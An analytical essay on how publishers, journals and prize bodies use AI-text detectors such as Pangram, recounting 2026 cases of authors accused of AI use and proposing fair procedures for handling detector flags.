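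Some companies check for AI use as part of a broader screening. PubShield, a Pangram partner, scans manuscripts for both AI use and plagiarism, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Smaller houses may prefer to ask writers about AI use. *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (McGrath, 2026) reports that Coach House Books, a Canadian publisher, expects its writers to be upfront about AI-generated material, and that its editorial director, Alana Wilcox, considers the existing tools unreliable. Her description fits many of the free detectors but is too harsh on the best commercial ones.

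Friedman reported in the spring that editors who use detectors on contracted work treat the result as a way to start a conversation with the author, and that some find it easier to raise a third-party score than to make what feels like a personal accusation. Friedman also finds nonfiction editors more likely than others to use detection services. Publishers usually buy a first novel when it is finished, but they buy much nonfiction from a proposal and a sample, so most of the text arrives after the author has signed. That may explain the difference.

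An editor who has worked with an author before also has better evidence than a detector provides. Biel has had established authors deny using AI when his editors could tell they had, because the tone and quality were so unlike most revisions. Comparing new pages with the author's earlier ones is a different test from comparing them with a chatbot's usual style. It can still mislead, since a new co-writer or a heavy-handed copy editor would also change the tone.

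If the conversation goes badly, the publisher has to rely on the warranty or an AI clause to reject the manuscript, and a detector's flag alone doesn't prove a breach of either.

After publication, anyone with a copy of the book can run a detector on it at any time. Publishers Lunch (2026), a trade newsletter, reported that an anonymous account on X used Pangram to accuse a novel of containing AI-generated text. The novel was in contention for France's Prix Goncourt, and its rights had sold in 20 countries. By this stage a publisher has paid for printing and publicity and must decide whether to defend the author. According to Warner, in *Book Publishing Doesn't Know What It Thinks About AI*, Simon & Schuster stood by one accused novel in the same week that another house's deal collapsed. A publisher that checks a manuscript before buying it can see the result an accuser would get with the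 same software, which is a good commercial reason to check even if the publisher isn't convinced by the score.

### Journals and conferences

Most scholarly publishers allow authors to use AI if they declare it, and publishers can use detectors to check whether the declarations are honest. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) did this by running Pangram on text that ten of its journals had received between 2021 and 2024. It checked 46,500 abstracts, about as many methods sections and nearly 30,000 comments from peer reviewers. In 2024, Pangram flagged 23% of abstracts and 5% of review reports. Less than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the AACR requires it, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

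If that quarter refers to authors whose abstracts were flagged, more than 17% of all abstracts contained undeclared AI text. The flagged share of 23% is plausible, since Nakajima and Mizuno cite a separate estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 contained text modified by a language model. Errors about individual authors hardly matter in a survey like this, because a few false flags in a thousand would barely change the overall share.

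Authors of scholarly books are not much more open about using AI. In an Oxford University Press survey, about 46% of authors who had published a book in the past year had used AI on the manuscript, according to Publishers Lunch. Of these authors, 8% had fully disclosed their use and 39% had not, so only about one AI user in six had fully disclosed it. But the most common uses included editing, finding literature and managing references, and some publishers don't require authors to declare all of these. Penn State University Press' *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* requires disclosure when AI generates, substantially drafts or reorganises text, but exempts light copyediting, so a detector's flag on a lightly copyedited chapter would not show that its author had broken the rule.

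According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), only a "negligible percentage" of scholarly authors disclose their AI use. This is a problem for journals that chose disclosure because they distrusted detectors. In *AI Policy* (2025), Reiter and Berinsky, the editors of the *American Journal of Political Science*, describe conversations in which journal editors worried about the lack of reliable tools and leaned towards requiring disclosure over active policing. The best detectors have since done well in independent tests on human-written text, which weakens that reason for avoiding them. A journal that uses a detector mainly to find undeclared AI text still has to decide what to do when it finds some.

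Scholarly rules also vary more than the usual contrast with trade publishing implies. CJAM's *Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Canadian Journal for the Academic Mind, bans generative AI for any purpose. NYU Law Review's *AI Author Policy* (2026) includes a "presumption of disclosure", under which authors who aren't sure whether something counts as AI use should assume that it does. An honest author only has to add a few lines to an addendum under that presumption, but can lose the essay under the one at *The New Atlantis*. Friedman reports that editors at the University of Chicago Press have begun to receive book proposals with AI statements, and that a statement is no reason to turn down the manuscript there.

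Some scholarly venues use detectors on individual submissions. *PNAS Nexus*, a sister journal of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, lists Pangram among the tools it uses in editorial assessment, according to Nakajima and Mizuno. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened every submission to its track for position papers, which argue a point of view, and rejected 178 (18.4%) without review.

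That percentage implies about 970 submissions. If Pangram wrongly flags at most 0.11% of human texts, the upper limit from Nakajima and Mizuno's test on abstracts, the conference should have expected at most about one wrong flag. If the rate on whole papers were 1%, it could have expected up to ten. The true figure may be above one because papers are longer than abstracts and contain reference lists and equations, which can produce false flags. Whether the other rejections were fair depends on how much AI help the track allowed and how much AI text Pangram had to find before the organisers acted.

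Trade publishers benefit from the length of books. A 200-word abstract may give a detector only one window, whereas a novel gives it hundreds, so an editor can see whether the flags form a pattern. But book publishers make fewer decisions than journals and conferences do, with more money at stake in each. Journals also have less reason to worry about copyright, because many articles appear under open licences that already let anyone copy them.

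Academic and trade publishing differ most in the consequences of a wrong verdict. A researcher whose paper is wrongly rejected loses some months but can submit it elsewhere, usually without anyone else knowing, although an allegation of misconduct would be far more serious. A novelist's agent often offers the book to all the likely buyers at once, so if one publisher flags it as AI-generated, the others can find out within a day.

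## What happened to authors whose books were suspected?

In 2026, four of the five writers described below lost a contract, an agent or a place on a prize list after someone suggested they had used AI, two of them within about a day. The fifth kept a prize. All five deny using AI to write their work, and it isn't clear from the public evidence whether any of them did.

### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette, another of the five largest trade publishers, bought it, released it in Britain that November and scheduled an American edition for April 2026. Readers had begun calling the book AI-generated months before Hachette announced the deal. In January 2026, a YouTube critic posted a video more than two and a half hours long about the book's repetitive phrasing and odd similes. The video drew over a million views.

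In *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year*, McIlroy (2026), a publishing consultant, describes how the complaint reached the *New York Times*. He heard about the book in February from an account executive at Pangram. He got the British ebook, removed the bonus material and sent the file to Pangram, which reported that 78.4% of the text was AI-generated. Originality.ai and GPTZero supported the finding, and he took the story to the newspaper. McIlroy had known Pangram's founder for a couple of years, and the company stood to gain from the publicity, though neither fact makes the scores wrong. He doesn't treat the scores as proof, and writes that there must be "an underlying presumption of innocence".

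According to The Washington Times (2026), Ballard told the *Times* that she had not used AI, but that an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published edition had, without her knowledge. She said she could not explain how because of planned legal action. A high score is compatible with her account, since Pangram flagged most of the old abstracts that Karr and colleagues had a model polish. But it doesn't confirm her account, because chapters that a model drafted from scratch could have received the same score.

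Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl* and withdrew the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies. The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* quotes the *Times* as saying that this appeared to be the first commercial novel a major house had pulled over evidence of AI use. Hachette said it had acted after a long and thorough review, but it announced the decision on the day the *Times* approached it, so if its account is true, the review must have begun earlier. The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* asks what the review consisted of and whether Hachette gave Ballard a chance to respond. McIlroy believes that Ballard had no chance to defend herself publicly. He also compared the two editions and found that Hachette had copy-edited the text, so at least one editor had read it line by line before the British release and had not stopped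 it.

### Jerry Falade's crime novel

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University, sold a first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, to Minotaur in July 2026 after an auction among 14 publishers. Reports of the deal's value ranged from $2 million to $4 million. Partway through the sale, an editor raised concerns about AI. On 29 July, Falade's agents at Europa Content withdrew the book, telling publishers that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved".

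Marc Gerald, one of the agents, told The Bookseller that Falade had given conflicting answers about AI use, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). The agents didn't say that a model had written the book. They say in their email, quoted in Taiwo's *Nigerian author Jerry Falade loses $2m book deal over AI allegations* (2026), that they discussed AI with Falade during submission and trusted his assurance that he had not used it in writing or editing. Falade says nobody asked him.

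The agents say that no detector decided the matter. Falade feared that someone had put the book through faulty detection software, but Gerald denied it. SmarterArticles reports that the agency did not use a detector but that some trade publications ran the manuscript through Pangram. Falade says a journalist also scanned it without his consent and produced a report counting 18 "not X, but Y" sentences and 46 em dashes. In a 90,000-word novel, that would be about one em dash every 2,000 words, which does not prove that AI wrote it.

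Falade has offered time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages as evidence. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI for research but not for writing, according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). That distinction may explain part of the dispute, because a writer who looked up facts with a chatbot could honestly answer "no" when asked whether AI wrote the book and "yes" when asked whether he had used AI. Only the exchanges between Falade and the agents could show whether that happened.

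Plagiarism Today points out that the agents gave up a commission of at least $300,000, and infers that they must have had serious reservations. The inference is sound, but it is only about the agents' confidence in their client. An agent who sells a doubtful manuscript risks losing the trust of every editor who bid for it, so withdrawing could be sensible even if the client was probably honest. The editor's original concern remains unclear, as do the details of how Falade's answers changed.

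### Jamir Nazir's prize story

In May 2026, the Commonwealth Foundation named Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer, the Caribbean regional winner of its short story prize for "The Serpent in the Grove". The literary magazine *Granta* published the winning stories on its website. Readers soon claimed on social media that Nazir's story showed signs of AI writing, and some ran parts of it through detectors, according to Dawn's *Short story contest marred by 'AI allegations'* (2026). Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was very likely written by AI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who studies AI, ran the story through the detector Pangram, which scored it 100%. Scroll.in reports claims that two other regional winners' stories scored 100% and 88%.

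*Granta* had no part in choosing the winners. Its publisher says in Rausing (2026), *Rausing Statement*, that the magazine showed the story to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude also listed a few passages, including one about a morning greeting, as evidence against pure AI authorship. Chatbots vary widely in how well they recognise AI text, so Claude's answer adds little to the Pangram score.

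All five regional winners personally told the Foundation that they had used no AI, according to *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence* by Lovelace, a critic of the decision to clear them. The Foundation then spent a month on a review. Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026) reports that the Foundation talked to each winner in detail about how they had worked, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. The Foundation used no AI tools, citing concerns about artistic ownership and consent for unpublished work. Those concerns apply well to drafts and to the thousands of losing entries, but less well to stories that anyone could already read on *Granta*'s website.

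The Foundation cleared all five on 22 June. On 1 July it named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

Chance is a poor explanation for the three high scores. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged one human story in 1,000, well above its measured rate on most prose, the chance of at least one wrong flag among five stories would be about 0.5%. Either models supplied some of the wording, or some quality these stories share causes Pangram to misclassify them. The Foundation's review is evidence for the second explanation, but outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is without seeing the drafts.

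The Foundation stood by its verdict but moved the opening of the 2027 prize from the autumn to January to strengthen its safeguards, according to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026). The Art Hub (2026) reports that *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize.

### Thélyson Orélien and the Prix Goncourt

Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, won the Prix du Roman Fnac for a first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"). On 2 September 2026, the Académie Goncourt put it on a list of 16 novels for France's most prestigious literary prize. *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (Murua, 2026) reports that the Goncourt pays its winner about 10 euros but can add hundreds of thousands of sales.

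An anonymous account on X then used Pangram to claim that the novel contained AI-generated text. There were separate claims of plagiarism, which an AI-text detector can't test. Orélien denied using AI, as Nwafor reported on 24 September in *I didn't use AI to write my novel* (2026). The next day, the Académie removed the book from its list, before Orélien had finished presenting his evidence. He said at the time that he was putting together a file with his publishers to prove that he had written the novel, according to the Agence France-Presse report in The Citizen, *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims* (2026).

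By mid-October Orélien had stopped trying to prove his case. Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) reports that his Quebec publisher, Éditions du Boréal, confirmed this and that sales had slowed. A writer may give up without admitting anything, for lack of drafts, money or any hope of persuading people. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that in November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027, because of undisclosed use of generative AI. Rowohlt thus treated the accusation as settled, though Orélien had denied it two months earlier. It is unclear whether Rowohlt had evidence beyond the public accusations, and how much weight the Académie gave to the plagiarism claims.

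### Eleven drafts of *Wild Horse Country*

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, a Canadian who lives in England, wrote a romance set on a Nevada sanctuary for wild horses. Before submitting it, her agent, Sara O'Keefe, checked portions with two AI detectors, and neither flagged them. In November 2026, while O'Keefe was selling the book in several countries, a British publisher reported that another detector, Pangram, indicated AI generation.

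Mertens had also given O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. Mertens admitted using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but denied using a language model for the prose. According to O'Keefe's letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reprinted, the concerns reached O'Keefe at nine in the morning. By the time she wrote the letter later that day, she had consulted the agency's two managing directors, dropped Mertens as a client and begun unwinding every deal.

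The deals reportedly included offers from the Netherlands and Italy and a German publisher's pre-empt for two books (an offer high enough to take them off the market before an auction), according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). Mertens has since said that drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the novel, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026).

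O'Keefe called the Pangram result "very concerning" but didn't give a percentage in the letter or say which chapters were affected. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the Grammarly corrections Mertens accepted could explain the result.

### Who ran the detector, and who got a hearing

| Work | Who ran a detector | What the author offered | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
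| *Shy Girl* | Pangram, for a consultant | A statement that her editor had used AI without her knowledge | Hachette | Cancelled |
| *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* | Reportedly trade publications and a journalist | Drafts, notes and messages | The author's agents | Withdrawn |
| "The Serpent in the Grove" | A professor and other readers | Denial; the review examined winners' drafts and notes | Commonwealth Foundation | Cleared, then won overall |
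| *C'était ça ou mourir* | An anonymous account on X | A file he stopped compiling | Académie Goncourt | Removed from the list |
| *Wild Horse Country* | The agent, then a British publisher | Eleven drafts and a notebook | The author's agent | Withdrawn |

A detector clearly decided the outcome only for *Wild Horse Country*. O'Keefe had no doubts about the book until the Pangram result, and cited no other evidence against Mertens. Readers had complained about *Shy Girl* for a year before the scores led to a newspaper story, which forced Hachette to decide. Falade's agents blamed his answers, and the Commonwealth Foundation set the scores aside.

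In four of the five cases, the people reported to have run a detector had no part in the decision and no duty to the author. Anyone can run a detector on a published book, and doing so is becoming easier. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) describes a partnership that lets readers of Substack newsletters scan posts with Pangram, which one critic quoted in the article summed up as "guilty until proven human". Scanning an unpublished manuscript is more serious, because the author hasn't offered it to the public and may never learn who has a copy.

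Outsiders have exposed texts that editors should have looked at more closely. But they mostly scan books they already suspect, and they have no reason to publicise a score of zero. If someone scanned 500 human-written novels with Pangram 4, about six would have a passage wrongly flagged as AI-generated, going by the company's reported error rate. A careless accuser could post those six without mentioning the other 494. Chance errors like these can't produce scores as high as 78% or 100%, so the size of the score matters a great deal, as does whether the accuser is willing to publish the whole report.

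Only Nazir clearly had a hearing, in which the decision-makers examined evidence of how he had worked before they ruled. Falade's agents asked him further questions, though the two sides disagree about what they had asked before. O'Keefe had Mertens's drafts and her denial, but took less than a day to decide. Hachette hasn't explained what chance it gave Ballard to respond, and Orélien was still collecting documents when the Académie ruled. Nazir was also the only author the decision-makers cleared, but the Foundation had left detectors out of its review, so a hearing that also weighed detector results might have ended differently.

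Institutions reached opposite decisions on similar evidence. Drafts and notes satisfied the Foundation but not O'Keefe. A score of 78.4% preceded the end of *Shy Girl*, but Nazir won despite a score of 100%. Simon & Schuster stood by *Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe, although Chakrabarty and colleagues' sales study suggested that about 60% of it might be AI-generated. KERA reports that the publisher denied the accusation. The book's hardcover came out on 28 July, as Warner notes, the day before Falade's deal collapsed.

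Different stakes partly explain these outcomes. Doubtful copyright mattered little to the Foundation, which was honouring a story rather than paying millions for exclusive rights. Simon & Schuster had a popular book ready for the shops, whereas the publishers bidding for *Wild Horse Country* could still withdraw without losing much. What happened to an author therefore depended partly on how much the other party had already committed when the accusation was made.

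### Do some authors meet more suspicion?

Falade, who is Black, believes that race contributed to the scrutiny. According to SmarterArticles, he described "a troubling assumption" that a Black writer's successful work could not be their own. In *The $2.5 Million Question*, Niumata writes that major deals with other Black authors also fell through in 2026 under similar suspicion, and argues that people should take the concern seriously. Literary Hub's essay *Whose Language?* (2026), published after the Caine Prize for African writing was awarded, discusses the accusations of AI use that now follow literary prize-winners.

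Of the five writers here, one is Nigerian, one is Trinidadian and one is Haitian-Canadian. This fits the concern but is weak evidence for it, because the cases became known through news coverage and nobody knows how many comparable authors were never examined. The Commonwealth prize also draws winners from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean by design, and another suspected story came from Malta.

The leading detectors show little measured bias against non-native writers of English, although some free ones are still unreliable. But even an unbiased detector could lead to unequal accusations if people scanned some groups' books more than others'. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 honest authors, and a detector wrongly flags one book in 1,000 in both. If readers scan half the books in the first group and a twentieth of those in the second, they will wrongly accuse, on average, about five authors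 in the first and half an author in the second. Guilty authors in the first group would also be caught ten times as often. Comparing detectors' error rates wouldn't reveal this bias. That would take records of whose books get scanned, and anonymous accusers don't keep public ones.

The evidence about second-language authors is mostly indirect. Nigeria and Trinidad have long literary traditions in English, and Orélien's novel is in French, so none of these cases clearly concerns a writer whose English someone mistook for a machine's. A judge unfamiliar with a regional style might still mistake it for AI writing. Nazir's case is a small counterexample, because Claude treated a passage with a distinctive local greeting as a sign of human writing. Critics of "The Serpent in the Grove" also accused one of the prize's jurors, a Jamaican novelist, of using AI to write the story's blurb, according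 to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

### Writing to avoid suspicion

A report that counts em dashes can show honest writers what to avoid. Some now cut dashes and "not X, but Y" sentences, or avoid similes that a hostile reader might call mechanical. It's hard to know how common this is, because readers can't see what a writer left out.

These changes may calm a suspicious reader, but they do little against a trained detector. Suvanto and colleagues' classifiers did just as well on excerpts without punctuation. Swapping plain words for unusual ones can fool a simple perplexity detector but may backfire with a trained one. According to SmarterArticles' account of the Suvanto experiment, GPT-4.1 tended to replace "said" with words such as "remarked" or "responded", and its vocabulary was about 22% more varied than the novelists'. A writer who did the same would therefore look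 more like AI to those classifiers. No single style is safe, and writers rarely know which tool an editor will use.

Other writers are changing how they work instead. Falade and Mertens could both produce drafts and notes, and Plagiarism Today urges writers to keep a version history and back up their research. The site also added a statement about AI to its own pages, although its author says he doesn't write with it. Keeping records is harder for a poet who composes while walking or a novelist who burns old drafts than for someone who types every draft into the same document, though neither habit involves AI.

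McIlroy expects authors who use AI to hide it because, he argues, after *Shy Girl* an author who admits that a model wrote even one sentence risks losing the contract. If he is right, these cases will lead dishonest writers to deny using AI and honest ones to document their work, without making it easier for editors to tell them apart.

### Why few lawsuits have followed

Ballard said she was pursuing legal action, Falade hired a lawyer and Mertens was reportedly taking legal advice. But few such disputes had reached a court by early December 2026, and the law on AI in book contracts remains largely untested. Friedman told KERA that nobody will know where the line is "until there are court cases that examine it".

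The Authors Guild warns that a breach of the originality warranty may let the publisher end the whole agreement, which discourages authors from suing publishers. If, as Ballard says, her editor put AI wording into the novel without telling her, she may have done nothing dishonest but could still have broken the warranty she gave Hachette. Her stronger claim would be against the editor, whom she reportedly intends to sue.

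Falade and Mertens face a different obstacle, because their agents withdrew the books. Agents generally have more freedom to stop representing a client than publishers have to abandon a signed contract. A publisher that has only made an offer may owe the author nothing. Reports differ on how far Falade's American deal had progressed, and the American rights to Mertens's book hadn't yet sold.

Authors could also sue an accuser for defamation, but the wording of the accusations makes this difficult. Falade's agents said only that they could not authenticate the manuscript, and O'Keefe reported a doubt and a test result. None of them said outright that the author lied. The person behind an anonymous X account may be hard to identify. In American courts, a person suing over a matter of public concern generally has to prove that the accusation was false, which means proving that no machine wrote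 the book. In England, where Mertens lives, the defendant has to prove that the accusation was true, but the claimant must show serious harm and the defendant may have other defences.

Suing is also expensive and can mean giving up privacy. The other side's lawyers could ask for drafts, messages and records of chatbot use, so an author who had used AI only for research could have to explain every query. The sums at stake are often too small to justify a lawsuit. If Ballard earned a 7.5% royalty on a £10 paperback, the 1,800 copies sold in Britain would have brought her about £1,350. The loss of the American edition and of her reputation was surely much larger, but a court would need evidence of how many copies an unpublished book would have sold.

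## How could a publisher use a detector fairly?

Few authors can afford to sue over a wrong accusation, so their protection depends mostly on what a publisher does between receiving a flag and making a decision. Trade publishers can get advice on this from the Authors Guild, and scholarly publishers from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE).

### What the Authors Guild and COPE advise

The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) came out in the autumn, after publishers had cancelled several books. The Guild asks authors to be open about their use of AI. It doesn't ask publishers to give up detectors but, according to Jane Friedman, wants them to use the tools transparently and with the author's permission. The Authors Guild had already set out in May what else it expects of publishers:

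- Never rely on a detector alone.
- Disclose the method used to check manuscripts.
- Keep up with changes in the tool's accuracy.
- Give authors a full and fair chance to defend themselves.
- Never cancel a contract or pull a book only because of an accusation or a detector's result.

The Guild adds that breaking the last rule would be a material breach of contract, one serious enough for the author to treat the contract as over and claim damages. Courts haven't tested this yet. The claim is strongest when the publisher has only a detector score, because a score doesn't show that the author broke a promise. If the author's own messages later showed that a chatbot wrote six chapters, a court might well side with the publisher. Many trade contracts let a publisher reject a manuscript it finds editorially unsatisfactory, without making any finding about AI. The Guild's argument also can't help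 a writer who has an offer but no contract.

COPE has more than 13,000 member journals and organisations, according to Western University's *Scholarly publishers, authors, and the use of AI*. Its debates have favoured disclosure over detection. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) describes a COPE forum that recommended that journals give concrete examples of acceptable AI use, provide disclosure templates, and ask about AI in their submission systems. Editors and reviewers would have to declare their own use too. But editors at the forum were unsure what to do about an author they suspected of undeclared use. In August 2025, COPE made non-disclosure a ground for retraction, according to Blake (2026), *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*. The American Library Association's ethics guidelines for its own monographs (ALA, 2026) refer editors to COPE's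 practices.

Authors who expect to be penalized for admitting AI use have a reason not to admit it. Blake reports that only about 0.1% of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed any AI use. Some authors don't disclose because they are unsure when they have to. Oxford University Press found this uncertainty was widespread among academic authors, according to Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026). Others are probably afraid to disclose. An editor's post on The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) describes readers who treat an author's AI use as an excuse to dismiss the work, though the blog has since become stricter about disclosure.

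The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) proposes that authors take responsibility for the finished work instead of reporting each tool they used, and that publishers state clearly that AI use is not grounds for rejection. A trade publisher can't make that second promise, because long stretches of AI-generated text weaken the copyright it is buying. It could promise that declaring a permitted use will never count against an author, and that an author who admits a forbidden use before signing can withdraw the book quietly.

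Britain has no agreed standard for authors to cite. The Bookseller reported in October 2026 that the Society of Authors had withdrawn from its Ethical AI Charter about a week after launching it, because members objected.

### Before the scan

To use a detector fairly, a publisher should first publish a policy that lists the uses of AI it allows, names the detector, and explains how much flagged text will prompt questions and what could follow. Authors can't follow rules they haven't seen, and publishing the rules keeps the publisher from adjusting them to suit a result it already has. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, recommends that universities publish the false positive rate they assume and check it against the number of essays they scan. Publishers could do the same with manuscripts.

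The publisher then needs the author's written consent to a named tool and a stated purpose. *The detection wars* (Lynch, 2026) presents the objections of Orna Ross, director of the Alliance of Independent Authors, to Substack adding Pangram without consulting writers or offering a meaningful way to opt out. Many Substack writers didn't dispute that software can recognise AI text, but they wanted to know what the score measured and why Substack took no responsibility for how readers used it.

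McKean tells writers they can put a notice on a manuscript refusing permission to run it through detection software or a language model, but doesn't expect the notice to stop anyone. Consent also isn't entirely voluntary, since a first-time novelist can hardly refuse a condition that every large publisher sets. A publisher can reduce the pressure by asking for consent only when it seriously wants the book. It may decline to bid if the author refuses, but it shouldn't treat the refusal as an admission of using AI.

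Consent matters partly because scanning usually means sending an unpublished book to an outside company. A thriller may depend on a secret ending, and a memoir may contain other people's medical histories. The company's terms may also give it rights to the text. West (2026), in *The Uneasy New (Artificial Intelligence) Relationships*, lists unintended transfers of rights among the problems academic publishers face when using AI platforms. Terms can also change. Jane Friedman reports that Meta introduced commercial terms that might have let it train AI on publishers' material, then removed the word "train" after publishers protested.

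The Authors Guild wants editors and agents to get written permission before they upload a manuscript to a consumer chatbot, and to opt out of having the text used for training. Syracuse University Press forbids its staff to upload manuscripts to generative AI systems, including those licensed for business use. Either rule would stop an editor from pasting an author's chapters into a chatbot to ask whether AI wrote them. Neither clearly covers dedicated detectors, but the risks are much the same. The publisher should therefore get the detector company to agree in writing to delete the text, not to train on it and to claim no rights in it. The smaller, open version of Pangram avoids the problem because a publisher can run it on its own computer, but it wrongly flagged far more old web pages as AI-written than its setting allowed for.

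The publisher should also test the detector on the kind of text it will be used on. Unlike researchers, publishers have archives of unedited drafts that authors submitted before ChatGPT existed. With those authors' permission, a publisher could scan 100 of these drafts. Even if the detector flagged none, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, but the test would show whether the detector is useless on unedited fiction. The publisher should also scan some chapters generated with the latest models to see what the detector misses, and repeat both tests whenever the vendor releases a new version.

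### From a flag to a decision

The publisher should scan the whole book, because a sample can miss the chapters that matter, and where the flagged passages fall helps to explain why they were flagged. It should keep the full report, including the detector's version number, so that the author can later see exactly what the software flagged.

An editor should then read the flagged passages, mainly to look for innocent explanations. A flagged page might be a damaged table, or a scene in which a character talks to a chatbot and the novelist has deliberately imitated its style. Editors are less reliable at confirming a flag from style alone. Kreizman warns in *It's Getting Harder to Spot AI in Contemporary Publishing* that the clumsy phrases editors now recognise may disappear as models change. In nonfiction, the editor can check facts instead. According to the Authors Guild, the *New York Times*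 found more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and called them accidental. An invented quotation is evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on style, although the AI may have been used for research rather than drafting.

If the flags still need explaining, the publisher should ask the author specific questions, such as which tools they used on chapters 12 to 15, whether anyone else edited those chapters and what the text looked like before any such changes. The dispute over Falade's answers suggests that "Did you use AI?" is a poor question.

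Asking every author the same questions at the start makes this easier. In *How to avoid AI disasters like "Shy Girl"*, Josh Bernoff proposes a checklist of AI uses, from brainstorming to generating text for publication. Only the last could disqualify a book. Authors would also mark any passages taken largely from AI output. Bernoff would run every text through a detector too, but only to help editors decide when to be suspicious. The US Copyright Office has started to do something similar with registrations. Jane Friedman reports that its staff check each manuscript and sometimes email the author to ask how they used AI.

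The author needs to see the evidence before replying. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) describes a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews students' disputes with universities in England and Wales. A university had questioned an international student over a flag from Turnitin, a detector widely used in education, without showing the student the evidence beforehand or accepting a written defence. It had also dismissed the student's explanation about Grammarly without giving a reason. The adjudicator upheld the complaint in full. Publishers aren't bound by that decision, but they could avoid the same faults by sending the author the detector's full report and allowing, say, two weeks for a written reply.

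The decision should be made by someone other than the editor who raised the doubt, who may want it confirmed, or the editor who bought the book, who may want it dismissed. That person also needs a standard of proof. According to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, the University at Buffalo asks whether misconduct is more likely than not and requires evidence beyond the software. Requiring other evidence would suit publishers well, but "more likely than not" is too weak a standard for cancelling a book, since a wrong accusation does much more harm than a missed case.

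Authors should also be able to appeal to someone new. In another case that HEPI describes, a university penalised an autistic student over a flagged essay and cleared the student only on reconsideration. The same software had flagged the student's earlier work, which also turned out to be human-written. The second flag was probably not new evidence, since the software was reacting to the same style. An appeal that only reruns the detector would repeat the mistake.

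Authors can do very little without a way to appeal. In Times Higher Education's *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, a scholar describes how a journal wrongly decided that AI had written a paper. When the scholar challenged the decision, the editor only thanked the authors for their interest in the journal. Above the Law's *Dear Law Review editors* criticizes rejections without reasons, which leave authors unable to tell whether a detector was responsible.

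Until the process ends, a publisher should tell only the people who need to know about the flag. Lynch notes that Publishers Lunch initially withheld Falade's name and his novel's title to protect his privacy, but both soon became public. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a publisher acted fairly, as with Hachette's review of *Shy Girl*. A publisher could address this by reporting each year how many books it scanned, how many authors it questioned and how many it cleared, without naming anyone.

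### What drafts and notes can prove

Authors mostly offer records of how they worked. A record helps only to the extent that honest authors are more likely to have it than authors who used a model.

| Evidence | What it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts | The book developed over time, and the flagged wording first appeared in a particular draft | A model can do the revising between drafts |
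| Version history | The text grew through small additions and corrections | Text pasted from another program looks like generated text, and people can retype a chatbot's output |
| Notes and plans | The author worked out the plot and characters | They also make a good prompt |
| Earlier writing | The voice is the author's own | Styles change, and a beginner may have little to compare |
| Live discussion | The author can explain particular choices | Nervous people explain badly, and someone who directed a model closely also knows the book |

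Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that the author wrote the flagged chapters unaided. If 80% of authors who wrote unaided could produce drafts, and 60% of those who used a model could too, seeing drafts raises the chance only to 57%. A detailed version history might be much stronger evidence. If half of the unaided authors had one and only 5% of those who used a model could produce one, seeing it would raise the chance to 91%. If the author had none, the chance would fall to 34%, which is far from proof of AI use. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

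Friedman argues that drafts and notes prove little because writers can use AI at any stage of revision. A stuck novelist might give Claude all the notes and an unfinished manuscript, then ask it over many conversations to repair a plot hole, improve the ending and fix the pacing. The notes and early drafts would be genuine human work, and they would make the model's help more useful. Friedman therefore sees no point in authors creating records they wouldn't otherwise keep.

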